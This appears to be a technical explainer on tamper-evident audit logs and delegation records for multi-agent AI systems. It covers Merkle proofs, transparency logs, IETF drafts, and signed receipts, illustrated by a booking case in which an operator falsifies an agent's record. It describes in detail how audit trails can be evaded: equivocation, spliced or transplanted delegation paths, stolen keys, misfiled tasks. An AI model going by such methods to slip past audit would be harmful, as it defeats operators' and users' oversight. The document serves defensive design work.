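Here n0 = H(r0), n01 = H(n0, n1), n0123 = H(n01, n23), and so on up to T8 = H(n0123, n4567). Real systems also put a 0 in front of each record and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing. Dowling, Günther and colleagues explain in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* that this stops an attacker from passing off part of the tree as a record.

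An auditor who has the root T8 and a copy of r4 needs only three more hashes to check that r4 is in the log: n5, n67 and n0123. These are the siblings of the nodes on the path from r4 to the root. The auditor computes

1. n4 = H(r4)
2. n45 = H(n4, n5)
3. n4567 = H(n45, n67)
4. H(n0123, n4567), which should equal T8.

With the edited r4′, the first step gives a different value and so does the last. The three hashes, called an inclusion proof, do not contain the text of the other seven records.

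A proof for a log of N records takes about log₂ N hashes (Cox 2019, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*), so doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach measured proofs of about 3 KB for a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain would need 800 MB.

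### Consistency proofs

The root changes whenever the log grows. An auditor who saved an old root can use a consistency proof to check whether the new one belongs to the same log with records added or to a log that somebody has rewritten.

Suppose A's auditor saved the root when the log held four records. That root, T4, is the same value as n0123. Later the log keeper publishes T8 and supplies one hash, n4567. The auditor checks that

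H(T4, n4567) = T8.

If someone had removed the economy seats from r3 in the meantime, the new root would be H(n0123′, n4567). The log keeper could not find any value that combines with T4 to produce that root, because doing so would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

One hash is enough here because the old tree forms the left half of the new one unchanged. An auditor starting from three records would hold T3 = H(n01, n2) and need the four hashes n01, n2, n3 and n4567. The first two give T3 and all four give T8, so both roots must cover the same first three records. Cox calculates that a consistency proof needs at most about two hashes per level, or about 40 for a million records.

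T4 does not protect r4, which was added to the log later. Until someone outside saves a root that covers r4, the log keeper can freely replace r4, for example in the hours before a midnight anchor. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents the open-source log software Trillian, warns that without saved roots, someone could recalculate the whole tree around an altered record undetected.

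### A log that nobody checks

The older sealing schemes assumed that the machine writing the log could be trusted until an intruder took it over. Crosby and Wallach (2009) dropped that assumption. They treat the log keeper as untrusted from the start. It builds and signs the log alone, and it may be colluding with the people whose records it stores. They trust a client only while it submits a record. After that, even a client who colludes with the log keeper should be unable to change the record undetected. They also assume that at least one honest auditor receives the signed roots.

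In the flight case, this protects against B changing its record later, but not against B submitting a false record in the first place. If B's harness submits the true r4 at 14:00 and an honest auditor receives the new root, B's operator and the log keeper cannot work together to change the recorded order to an economy ticket at 18:00.

Their main argument is that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it. A log keeper that knows nobody will check a particular root can alter whatever that root covers undetected, so each root needs some chance of an audit. Auditors must check that a new record is in the log and that each new root extends the previous ones. With a hash chain, the second check requires every auditor to receive every record, and few would bother. With a tree, auditors can check only the roots and records that concern them.

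Auditors can also check a random sample of roots, and Crosby and Wallach note that this would almost certainly catch a log keeper who tampers regularly. But it would probably miss a single edit. If auditors examine 5% of roots and each act of tampering shows up in only one of them, a log keeper who tampers once has a 95% chance of escaping detection, compared with 0.6% for one who tampers a hundred times. B's operator needs to alter only one record, so it would be safer for A's and C's operators to check every record of a transaction they took part in. Each check takes a few hundred bytes of data.

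The prototype ran on one core of a desktop computer from about 2007. It added 1,750 events per second, spending 83% of the time on signatures, and would have reached 10,500 if other processors had done the signing. It produced 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 per second for events picked at random from the full log of 80 million, because the data for each proof had to be read from disk. The auditor's program could read only 480 proofs per second, which made it a bottleneck too.

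These speeds are fast enough for agents. At 10,000 records per agent per day, 1,750 events per second would serve about 15,000 agents. The slow figure matters more for disputes, because an auditor investigating a months-old booking needs records that are no longer in memory. However, a single investigation needs few proofs.

### Different histories for different readers

A log keeper can equivocate, meaning show different logs to different auditors, and still pass every audit if the auditors never compare roots. Suppose the keeper colludes with B's operator and maintains two trees that differ only in r4. It gives C's auditor the root T8, for the tree where r4 contains "business", and A's auditor the root T8′, for the tree where r4 contains "economy". Each auditor can verify an inclusion proof for the r4 they were shown, and each sees a log that only grows.

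Auditors who have been shown different versions of a log can expose the deception by exchanging tree heads. A tree head is a root and the number of records it covers, signed by the log keeper. Two tree heads for eight records with different roots prove the deception to anyone who has the log keeper's public key. If one auditor has a tree head for eight records and the other has one for twelve, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the log keeper cannot produce. Cox points out that a log keeper who gives a client a false tree head must keep up the deception forever, because the client will check every later tree head against the false one. One mistake about which client should see which version would reveal it. Because the tree heads are signed, the log keeper could explain the conflict only by claiming that someone else had taken over the server.

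Such exchanges are called gossip. Dowling and colleagues describe versions for the web in which browsers either leave tree heads with the websites they visit, for others to collect, or send them directly to an auditor they trust. They do not establish how long gossip takes to spread far enough to expose a dishonest log.

Delegation makes gossip harder. A hands the booking to B, and B orders from C, so A and C may never communicate, and the suspect operates B. B could carry tree heads in its messages and couldn't forge them, but it could pass on only those from the version of the log that the recipient already believes. A's and C's operators therefore need a way to exchange tree heads without going through B.

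A log witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it saw and adds its signature to the next one only if it receives a valid consistency proof between the two. It does not need to read the records. Auditors reject any tree head without enough witness signatures.

Auditors have to require signatures from more than half of the witnesses, and they all have to use the same list of witnesses. If they require signatures from k out of n witnesses, any two conflicting tree heads that meet the requirement must have at least 2k − n signers in common. With two out of three, at least one witness must have signed both histories, which an honest witness would never do. If only one out of three were required, the log keeper could show each history to a different witness, and both could sign in good faith.

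### Certificate Transparency

The web already relies on logs of this kind. A browser recognises a website by its certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to a public key. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities. In July 2011 an intruder at one of them, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, issued a valid certificate for google.com. Dowling and colleagues report that the fraud was discovered only on 28 August, after large-scale attacks on users in Iran.

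Under Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed and the IETF standardised, certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. Website owners, or services acting for them, watch the logs for certificates the owners never requested. In September 2015, Google employees discovered within three days that the authority Thawte had issued certificates for two Google subdomains without a request.

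The log only made the certificates visible. Google's staff recognised them as false because they knew what Google had ordered. A's operator could have spotted a business-class order on the day B placed it if it could read r4. If the shared log holds only hashes, to protect customers' privacy, A's operator cannot spot the order until B's operator discloses the text. Operators who want early warning as well as later proof will have to let the parties to a transaction read its records.

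When a certificate log receives a certificate, it returns a signed promise to add it within a published period, the maximum merge delay, and the website can start using the certificate at once. If a log for agents worked this way with a maximum delay of a day, it could take up to a day for a tree head to cover r4. During that time, if B's operator holds the only copy of the promise, the operator and the log keeper can agree to destroy it and log r4′ instead. But if B has to send the promise to C along with the order, C can produce it later.

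Dowling and colleagues observe that cryptography cannot force a log operator to add an entry it has promised to add. A broken promise does leave evidence, because anyone can compare the promise with a tree head from after the deadline and the list of entries that tree head covers. They also proved that a dishonest auditor cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry that the log includes, as long as the hash function and signatures are sound.

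### The IETF's architecture for signed statements

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for software, where the statements might be lists of components or security test results, but the format does not depend on the content. If B's operator used it for r4, the process would be as follows:

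1. B's operator, the issuer, signs r4, or only its hash if the text is confidential.
2. A transparency service, which runs the log, checks the signature and applies its registration policy. The policy is itself an entry in the log, so auditors can repeat the check.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which in SCITT means a signed inclusion proof.
4. Anyone with the statement, the receipt and the service's public key can verify the registration without contacting the service.

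The standard's sample receipt is for the last entry in a log of eight and contains three hashes. For r7 in the flight case, these hashes would be n6, n45 and n0123.

Each statement also names its issuer and a subject. If the subject is the booking number, an auditor can look up everything B's operator has registered under that number, and would find both versions of r4 if the operator had registered two. The operator could hide one by registering it under another subject or with another service, so A's and C's operators would have to agree beforehand which service and subject count.

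Birkholz and colleagues state that an issuer can make false statements, and that registration proves only that the issuer produced them. A reader also cannot assume that statements appear in the order in which issuers signed them, unless the service's policy guarantees it. B's operator could register r3 after r4, so the log alone would not show whether B knew about the economy seats when it placed the order. The standard requires every service to prevent equivocation, but the method depends on the kind of log the service uses.

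The architecture became RFC 9943 in June 2026, according to the working group's document page, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. It is a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. In July, the page listed a companion document on how software communicates with a transparency service as approved and awaiting publication. Eight of the fourteen related drafts on the page concerned AI, including formats for agents' actions and for permissions granted before an action. All were individual proposals that the group had not adopted.

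Slides from the IETF (2026) session in Vienna on 24 July describe self-reported trials of agent records on this infrastructure. In one, the participants registered a single signed statement with two independent transparency services, one running Microsoft's software, and both receipts verified. The seven parties involved had each devised their own rules for converting a record into bytes and an identifier. One learned "the hard way" that the log required the hash of an identifier's raw bytes, not of its hexadecimal text. Because of such differences, two implementations can give different answers about whether a record matches its receipt, even when both parties are honest. The presenter asked the group to standardise the conversion.

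At the same session, the chairs asked whether the group should finish its current work and close, take on a new charter, or keep a list of uses that other groups could build on. The group was still active in the autumn, when participants on the IETF (2026) mailing list discussed, from late September to mid-October, whether to adopt another receipt format.

### Write-once storage and blockchains

Write-once storage is also often proposed as a way to make logs unchangeable. It accepts new data but refuses to overwrite or delete what it holds. Unlike an anchor, it preserves the original text. An auditor with only a hash of r4 can tell that the record has changed but may never learn what it said. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft format for agent logs that works with SCITT, recommends write-once storage for archives in addition to signatures.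 But Crosby and Wallach note that such appliances are secure only if they operate correctly. The storage doesn't prove to an outsider that it operated correctly, or that B's operator didn't replace the whole device.

A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers copy and extend under common rules. Anchoring every agent record there separately would be wasteful, since one tree head can cover millions of records. An individual draft related to SCITT proposes using Bitcoin to date the entries of transparency services. On a public blockchain, the auditor does not have to trust any named company. How far the auditor can trust a private blockchain depends on which firms run it. If its only members were the operators of A, B and C, the auditor would be relying on the parties to the dispute.

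| Where the evidence is kept | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Time-stamping authority | The authority's clock and its control of its key |
| Hash printed in a newspaper | That independent copies of the paper survive |
| Transparency log with witnesses | That too few witnesses are dishonest to sign two histories |
| Write-once storage | The manufacturer and whoever administers the device |
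| Public blockchain | That no group controls enough of the network to rewrite it |
| Private blockchain | That too few of its members collude to rewrite it |

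## Proving who delegated to whom

An anchor can show that the wording of r4 has not changed since 14:00 on the day of the booking, but not that the order in r4 was connected to A's request. Only B's harness recorded that connection, in the field that refers to the event before r4.

Suppose another customer's agent, D, asked B for a business-class ticket the same afternoon, and B's harness wrote D's request into r4 as the reason for the order. Nobody edits the record afterwards, so every hash, signature and anchor verifies. An auditor who follows the reference will conclude that B carried out D's instructions correctly and never placed an order for A.

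A delegation edge is the link in a report that records one agent handing a task or authority to another. When the two agents have different operators, the edge joins two logs. Suppose agent A sends agent B a request, and B places an order. Each operator can show what its own agent did, but the statement that the order answered the request is B's claim. The call chain in Besanson's attribution tuple is a series of such edges.

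The access tokens that services already exchange do not prove who delegated to whom. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard, lets a service swap one token for another when it acts for somebody else, and the new token can list the earlier actors. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that this list is for information only, and that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the delegation path. If the token server checks each token separately, an intermediary with valid tokens from two different tasks could present them together and receive a properly signed token for a path that no task took.

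### The IETF audit architecture

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft architecture, revised on 7 September 2026, each party documents its own part in one of four kinds of record, with no central observer.

| Record type | What it captures | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, approvals, refusals and conversation between agents | r0, the user's request |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it took effect | r5, the ticket C issued |
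| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what scope and limits | r1, A's delegation to B |
| Authorization transition | A change in permission, such as a grant, an approval or a revocation | None, but the user's approval of an upgrade would be one |

All records of one task share a trace identifier, and each also names its parent, the event that led to it. In a shortened form of the draft's example format, r1 would look like this:

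```
{
  "event_id": "r1",
  "trace_id": "trip-17",
  "parent_id": "r0",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "A" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "B" },
  "scope": ["book.economy"]
}
```

An auditor collects every record with the trace identifier `trip-17` from the three operators, then follows the parent references from r5 back to r0. Services are supposed to record each request as they observed it at their own boundary, not as the agent reported it. If C's operator does this, the auditor can compare two descriptions of the order.

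But the identifiers are plain text, so anybody who has seen `trip-17` can put it in a record, and B's harness can write any parent. The example records also list the delegation chain as plain text, because the draft leaves the cryptographic version in the access token that authorised the call. Kühlewind and Birkholz list a format for that chain among the specifications still to be written.

A shared identifier also reduces the user's privacy, because every service that receives it can connect the user's activities across services. The draft suggests giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it.

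Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that their architecture does not solve: a service that refuses to record, operators who collude across all roles, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. The records could show what B ordered and under what authority, but they would not align B's model with the user's intent. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF so far. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session on forming a working group, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July.

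### Attacks on the path

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines what evidence an edge needs when the operators share no authority, no public log and no workflow agreed in advance. In the paper's system, each operator's runtime signs a record of its agent's part in the task, using a key that the agent never holds. The record includes a hash of the output the agent released, a reference to the parent record, an expiry time and a nonce (a random value used only once).

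In the flight example, vA, vB and vC are the three operators' records. They contain hashes of A's request to B (r1), B's order (r4) and C's ticket (r5). An auditor receives them as a path from A to C.

Liu and Yu consider four ways to falsify the structure of such a path, and a fifth attack that leaves the structure valid.

| Attack | In the flight case |
|---|---|
| Orphan | Somebody inserts a record for an agent to which nobody delegated |
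| Splice | Somebody removes vB and attaches vC to vA, so that A seems to have dealt with the airline directly |
| Transplant | Somebody moves a record from D's booking into the path for A's booking |
| Revised ancestor | Somebody changes vA to allow any cabin after B and C have acted on it |
| Fan-out | B starts fifty sub-agents where A allowed one |

In a fan-out, where one parent agent delegates to many children, every delegation is genuine, so checking a single path can't detect the fan-out. The parent has to sign a limit on the number of children, and the verifier has to keep a count of them.

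An attacker can get the other four past a verifier if the records contain no links, or only an unsigned hash of the parent. Signing each record separately stops an orphan, a transplant or a revised ancestor, but not a splice. If somebody removes vB, the signatures on vA and vC are still valid, and neither covers the other record.

The system has four trusted parts: the operator's runtime, its signing key, the registry that lists operators' keys, and the verifier. Agents, tools and the network may all be hostile. Trusting the runtime is a strong assumption in the flight case, where the suspect, B's operator, controls B's runtime. Liu and Yu acknowledge that if the runtime does not sign faithfully, the evidence no longer reflects the output. Edge protection is more useful against B's operator, because another operator can hold one of the keys.

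### Who signs the edge

Liu and Yu compare three designs. The simplest is a signed linked list, which is a hash chain whose consecutive records may belong to different operators. The child's record contains

prev_hash = SHA-256(Canon(parent)),

where Canon converts the parent's record into one fixed string of bytes. B's operator puts the hash of vA into vB and signs the result. Checking each record takes one hash and one signature verification.

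In the Merkle variant, the child's record contains the root of a Merkle tree over all the records in the path so far. An auditor can check a single ancestor with an inclusion proof. If the auditor checks the entire path, the root adds one more consistency check, but the child's operator is still the only signer.

In the third design, the co-signed graph, an edge between two operators needs a signature from each. For the edge from A to B, both sign the same transcript:

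τ = Canon(domain, SHA-256(Canon(vA)), v̄B)

- domain is a fixed label, which prevents anybody from passing off the signature as one made for another protocol.
- SHA-256(Canon(vA)) is the hash of A's record.
- v̄B is B's complete record with the list of edge signatures left empty, since a signature cannot cover itself.

The edge then carries the pair

σAB = (Sig_A(τ), Sig_B(τ)).

A's signature means that A's operator authorised this particular edge, and B's means that B's operator accepted it. B's operator then signs the finished record again. Edges between agents of the same operator, such as B and B1, need only that operator's signature.

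The transcript covers every field of B's record, including the hash of B's output. If B's operator changes "business" to "economy" in r4, as in the original example, it also has to change the hash in vB, and then A's signature on τ no longer verifies. C's signature fails as well, because the edge from B to C covers the hash of vB. B's operator would therefore need new signatures from both firms it is trying to deceive.

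B's operator might instead lie from the start by sending the business-class order while vB contains the hash of an economy order. C's operator could detect this immediately by hashing the order it received and comparing the result with the hash in vB, but it has to do this before it signs.

### A stolen key

The designs differ most when somebody steals a key. Suppose a thief has the private key of C's operator and wants to remove B from the delegation chain. B's operator would benefit, since the user would look for the fault at A or C. The thief writes a new record, vC′, that lists vA as its parent.

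With the signed linked list, the thief hashes the copy of vA that came with the original path, puts the hash in vC′, and signs with C's key. Both the hash and the signature are correct, so a verifier accepts the claim that A delegated to C directly. The Merkle variant fails in the same way, because the thief can compute a new root over vA and vC′ and sign it. Neither design requires A's operator to have agreed to the delegation.

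With the co-signed graph, the thief also needs A's signature on

τ′ = Canon(domain, SHA-256(Canon(vA)), v̄C′).

The verifier rejects the claim because A's operator never signed this edge. The operator's earlier signature was for an edge to B, so it covers vB and not vC′.

Liu and Yu formalize this as a theorem about a game in which the attacker receives one child operator's private key and may collect signatures that other operators make on genuine edges. The attacker wins by producing an edge that a verifier accepts even though the parent's key is safe and the parent never signed the edge. Using the steps above, the attacker wins with probability one against the linked list and the Merkle variant. The probability of winning against the co-signed graph is negligible.

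An accepted edge must contain the parent's signature on its transcript. If the parent never signed that transcript, the attacker must have forged the signature, which the security of the signature scheme rules out. The attacker's only other option is to find a second version of the parent's record with the same hash, so that one transcript fits both, which the security of SHA-256 rules out.

The theorem nearly restates the rule that the parent has to sign, and Liu and Yu describe the cryptography as standard. It does show why the Merkle variant is no improvement here, since more hashing binds the child's claim to more data but the child is still the only one making it.

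A thief can do less with a parent's key. If someone steals A's key and changes vA to allow any cabin, the changed record no longer matches the hash that B's operator signed. All three designs expose the mismatch, as long as B's key is safe.

### The depth of a path

A path can be incomplete even if every signature the auditor receives is valid. Somebody could withhold vA and present only vB and vC, so that the task seems to begin with B. Each record therefore contains a signed depth, the number of records from the start of the path up to and including itself. The genuine vC has a depth of three, so a verifier that receives only two records rejects the path.

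The depth field does not help against the thief with C's key, who can write a depth of two into vC′ and present two records. It also detects only missing ancestors. If somebody drops vC, the path ends at vB, whose depth of two matches the two remaining records. An auditor who starts from the ticket will already have vC, but one who starts from A's log might not learn that C existed.

### Tests and measurements

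Liu and Yu generated 27,000 falsified paths, and their verifier accepted none. They ran each of the five attacks 1,000 times against each design, checking only the ancestry, which gave 15,000 cases. They generated the other 12,000 by repeating the four structural attacks with all the checks, including output hashes and nonces. The experiment stopped if the verifier crashed unexpectedly, so that a crash could not be counted as a rejection.

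These figures show that the program performs the checks in its design. They don't measure the strength of the cryptography, since random changes to a record would almost never produce a valid signature anyway. Liu and Yu also wrote the list of attacks themselves, so it would not include a mistake they didn't think of.

A second test ran a live workflow on one computer, with separate processes for a parent's signer, a child agent and a tool server. The parent found the child through its published description and sent it a task. The child called a tool, and a local language model wrote the answer. Each condition had 30 tasks.

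| Condition | Tasks that finished correctly | Mean total time | Evidence per task | Claim made with only the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 30 of 30 | 770.8 ms | None | Impossible to audit |
| Signed linked list | 30 of 30 | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 30 of 30 | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

Using the co-signed graph took 42 ms (5.5%) longer than using no evidence. The linked list took longer still, although it does less work, so some of the difference probably comes from variation in the model's speed, and 42 ms is not a precise measure of the added time. The parts that Liu and Yu timed separately add up to about 28 ms (11.6 ms to issue the evidence and 16.7 ms to verify it completely), compared with 681 ms for the model.

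They also placed the two signers and a coordinator on three Amazon Web Services (AWS) machines in different data-centre zones. The verifier accepted all 1,000 valid paths. Issuing the evidence took 3.7 ms on average, and complete verification took 5.0 ms. The verifier rejected a replayed record, a parent missing from the registry and a child whose key Liu and Yu had revoked. When the parent refused to sign, the system issued no evidence. The timings leave out encrypted connections and key-management services, which a real deployment would use. In both tests the same people ran every machine, so the results don't show how the handshake would work between firms with different software and competing interests.

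The prototype also converts records to bytes by its own rules rather than the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, so a genuine delegation edge between operators running different software could fail to verify.

### What co-signing depends on

The co-signed graph gives no protection if both ends of an edge are dishonest. A verifier would accept the false direct edge if A's and C's operators both signed it, or if a thief signed it with both keys.

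An operator can also rewrite the part of a path that lies entirely within its own systems. B and B1 have the same operator, and no other firm's signature covers the record of B1's search. B's operator can therefore replace that record with one in which B1 found no economy seats, and all three designs accept the replacement.

The key registry has to restrict who can join. If registration were open, one person could enrol two invented operators and sign both sides of a delegation between them. Liu and Yu assume that somebody admits only legitimate operators, but they don't say who would do this for firms that share no authority.

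The parent must also be online when the edge is created, and if it refuses or responds too late, the delegation fails. The parent can therefore withhold evidence of a delegation. In the live test, the parent signed only after the child had called its tool and written its answer. If booking agents worked in the same order, A's operator could learn that B had bought a business-class ticket and then refuse to sign. The purchase would stand, but B would have no co-signed proof that A had asked for a flight. B's operator can protect itself by requiring a signed copy of r1 before B starts work.

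### AIP and HDP

Two other agent protocols also record delegation but assign the signing differently. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a token made of signed blocks. The user's system signs the first block, which states the permissions, a spending limit and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates appends a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent, gives a reason and narrows the permissions. If A's block allowed B to buy only economy seats, B could not append a block that let C sell B a business-class seat.

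In AIP, the parent agent signs each delegation. A thief with C's key cannot claim a direct delegation from A, because that requires a block signed by A. A thief with A's key can delegate any of A's permissions to anyone. Prakash states that AIP provides no defence once an attacker has an agent's private key. Version 1 has no working key revocation and relies on tokens that expire in under an hour. Expiry limits new misuse, but an auditor who examines the forged delegation months later will still find a valid signature.

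The child does not have to sign that it accepted the task. The agent that does the work may append a signed completion block when it finishes, with a hash of the result and the cost. Until it does, A's operator can show that A addressed a delegation to B, but not that B accepted it.

How firmly a block identifies its signer depends on the implementation. AIP's longer tokens use a format called Biscuit. According to *Struct biscuit_auth::Biscuit*, the Biscuit library's documentation on docs.rs, a program can discard the key pair for an ordinary new block as soon as it has added the block. Such a key identifies nobody, so the signature doesn't prove that the delegator named in the block signed it. Biscuit also has third-party blocks, and according to docs.rs, a reader can trust that their contents come from the holder of a particular external key. An auditor needs to know which kind of block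 an AIP system wrote before relying on it as A's statement.

Prakash tested AIP with 600 attacks of six kinds, including attempts to widen permissions, reuse expired tokens and alter a token's text. AIP rejected all of them, but none used a stolen key.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a version of the Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP) in which one party, the issuer, does all the signing. The issuer creates and signs a token containing the user's request. Each agent that handles the task adds an entry, called a hop, summarizing what it is doing, and the issuer signs the hop with the same key. Dalugoda excludes theft of that key from the threat model, treating it as an operational problem rather than a protocol problem.

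A later revision of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, from October (Dalugoda, 2026), acknowledges that a signature on a hop shows only that the issuer recorded a claim about the named agent. It does not show that the agent agreed to the hop or knew about it, because the agent signed nothing. In the flight case, the issuer would probably be A's operator, which could write a hop in which B accepts an economy-only order, or one that omits B. Agents have no HDP keys to steal, but anyone who steals the issuer's key can forge the entire chain. Anyone can also delete hops from the end of a chain, and the rest will still verify.

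HDP's token contains the user's request, in the user's own words where practical, next to each agent's reading of it. An auditor could see "a cheap economy fare" turn into "the best available seat" at a particular hop, even if every agent stayed within its permissions. These records are only as reliable as whoever wrote them, so if a component outside the agent's control exists, the October draft recommends that it record the hops.

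The same draft describes a planned option for agents to sign their own hops. Each delegation would use a new key, which the delegator would sign into the chain. Dalugoda notes that the plan does not yet address keys stolen during a task.

| Design | Who signs the edge from A to B | What a thief can do with B's key | What a thief can do with A's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed linked list or Merkle variant | B's operator | Claim any visible record as B's parent | Write new records for A, but not change one that B has already hashed |
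| Co-signed graph | Both operators | Rewrite edges inside B's own systems | Rewrite edges inside A's own systems |
| AIP | A | Pass on the authority B received and sign results in B's name | Delegate anything A may do to anyone |
| HDP | The issuer | Nothing, because agents have no HDP keys | Forge the whole chain if A's operator is the issuer, otherwise nothing |

In a dispute between operators, the co-signed graph is the strongest evidence of the four, because neither side can later deny an edge or invent one alone. It is also the most demanding to run. Within one company, where a single operator controls all the keys, a second signature adds little, and Liu and Yu recommend the linked list there.

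### The right agents and the wrong task

Even when every delegation is genuine, an action can be attributed to the wrong person. The October draft of HDP describes an agent working for both Alice and Carol, who have each authorised updates to the same dataset. If the agent makes an update for Carol but records it under Alice's token, the record passes verification and falls within what Alice authorised. The update is then attributed to Alice, and no record of it appears under Carol's token. Dalugoda states that HDP cannot detect this.

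B is in the same position if both A and D have asked it for a flight. Both really did delegate to B, and D's request allowed business class. Co-signing forces B's operator to choose a task when it places the order, because C signs the hash of vB, and vB names its parent. Moving the order from A's task to D's after the refund claim arrives would invalidate C's signature. But if B's operator files the order under D's task from the start, and D's operator co-signs an order that looks like the one it wanted, every signature will be valid. The discrepancy would then be in the airline's booking, which lists A's user as the passenger instead of D's.

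## Evidence that the agent's operator did not write

The airline's booking can expose a misfiled order because B's operator cannot write to the airline's records. An auditor can deliberately look for such evidence. A record's independence depends on who holds the key that signed it and who saw the event it describes.

The best evidence comes from somebody who handled the order and whose key B's operator cannot use. A time-stamping authority that signs the hash of r4 has its own key but never received the order. B's harness recorded the order leaving, but its key belongs to B's operator.

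### Ranking the writers

The table ranks possible records of B's order by who wrote them, from weakest to strongest evidence against B's operator. A gateway is a program that an agent's outgoing calls pass through.

| Writer | Who controls the key | What it sees | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | B's operator | Its own messages and reasoning | Anything, including actions it never took |
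| B's harness | B's operator | Every call it makes for the model | Anything, if the operator changes its code or its log |
| Gateway run by B's operator | B's operator | Calls that pass through it | Anything the operator wants, though the agent alone can't alter it |
| C, the called service | C's operator | The order as it arrived and the ticket | The order or the ticket, if C's operator is dishonest |
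| Third party that relays the order | The third party | The order and the reply in transit | Both messages, if somebody bribes or hacks it |

The third party ranks above C only because C's operator is a party to the dispute. It has less information than C, since it can't see what happened inside the airline's systems. Few orders pass through such a relay, and firms may not want one to read their traffic.

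Many existing tools belong in the first three rows. Halo-record is a Python package that runs inside the agent and writes a hash-chained log. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, points out that the latest hash proves nothing to a customer if the operator also runs the witness that stores it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines signed records of decisions to allow or refuse a call. In the accompanying software, according to Figuera, a proxy between the agent and the tool signs these records for whoever runs the proxy. A second account written by a process outside the harness has the same weakness if the operator also runs that process.

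The draft format for agent conversations by Birkholz and colleagues has an optional field that names the recording tool separately from the agent, so that readers can judge how far to trust the tool. The field contains a name and perhaps a version, and the operator can enter anything for either. Knowing that a separate program made the record helps readers guard against a misbehaving agent, but not against an operator who runs both programs.

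### Receipts from the called service

A receiver-signed receipt is a signed statement by the called service about the request it received and what it did in response. A SCITT receipt, by contrast, is a log's proof that it contains an entry. Sello, Figuera's protocol for receiver-signed receipts, encrypts them and publishes them in a transparency log. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which a lost tag cannot report its own position. Instead, passing iPhones that the tag's owner doesn't control send encrypted sightings that only the owner can read.

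Sello's "owner" is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the private key for reading receipts. Suppose that the user is the owner, and that B presents a token issued for the user's trip when it orders from C. The protocol then works as follows:

1. C checks the token issuer's signature on B's token.
2. C issues the ticket, or refuses.
3. C writes a short description of the action, the receipt body.
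4. C encrypts the body with the user's public key, which it takes from the token.
5. C signs the encrypted body together with a readable header.
6. C submits the result to a transparency log, usually one that the token lists, and the log returns an inclusion proof.

In symbols,

receipt = Sign_C(header, Encrypt_user(body)).

The body contains hashes of the order and the ticket instead of their text.

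| Field in the body | Content for B's order |
|---|---|
| `agent-identifier` | A value derived from the hash of the token |
| `action-type` | A tool call |
| `action-input-hash` | SHA-256 of the order, which says "business" |
| `action-output-hash` | SHA-256 of the ticket |
| `result-status` | Success |
| `timestamp` | 14:00 by C's clock |

The airline has no directory where it can look up the user's key. If C asked B for it, B's operator could supply its own key, and the user could not read the receipt. Sello therefore puts the user's key inside the token, which the issuer signs. Replacing the key would invalidate the signature, and C would reject the token.

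The header stays readable so that the user can find the receipt. It identifies the key C signed with, the log, and the SHA-256 hash of the token. Outsiders can see that C dealt with the holder of some token, but not what the holder ordered. Anyone with the token can compute the same hash and list all its receipts, so Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 unpredictable bits.

To reconstruct what happened, the user or an auditor helping the user does the following:

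1. Hash the exact bytes of the token.
2. Ask each trusted log for entries with that hash in the header.
3. Check that the log named in each header is the one that returned the entry.
4. Verify the inclusion proof against a root that log witnesses have signed.
5. Look up the service's public key in a registry of service identities.
6. Verify the service's signature.
7. Decrypt the body with the user's private key, which fails if somebody has changed the header.
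8. Read the body.

A receipt counts only if steps 3 to 7 all succeed. Step 5 requires trusting whoever maintains the registry, because a false entry would let an impostor sign as the airline. In the current version the registry is a signed file, which Figuera calls a stopgap. A user who loses the private key can never read the old receipts.

### C's receipt and the edited r4

C's operator kept no copy of the order. With Sello it wouldn't need one, because its receipt preserves the order's hash. After the refund claim, B's operator hands over the edited r4′, which says "economy". The auditor puts the order in r4′ into the fixed form that Sello uses for hashing and compares:

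- SHA-256(order with "economy") ≠ `action-input-hash`
- SHA-256(order with "business") = `action-input-hash`

The first line shows that r4′ and the receipt describe different orders. The auditor gets the second line by changing one word back and hashing again. This works only if the auditor knows every other detail of the order exactly. If B's operator had also altered the order number, the second line would not show a match, but the first would still show the mismatch.

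B's operator cannot repair the mismatch, because it can neither sign for C nor remove the receipt from the log.

However, the mismatch alone doesn't prove which operator lied. C might have received an economy order, issued the wrong ticket by mistake, and signed a receipt for a business-class order to hide the error. A log entry from shortly after 14:00 makes this less likely, since the user didn't complain until 16:00, but C could have noticed its mistake at once. C's evidence would be much stronger if B had to sign each order and C kept the signed copy, because C could not have forged B's signature on an order for a business-class ticket.

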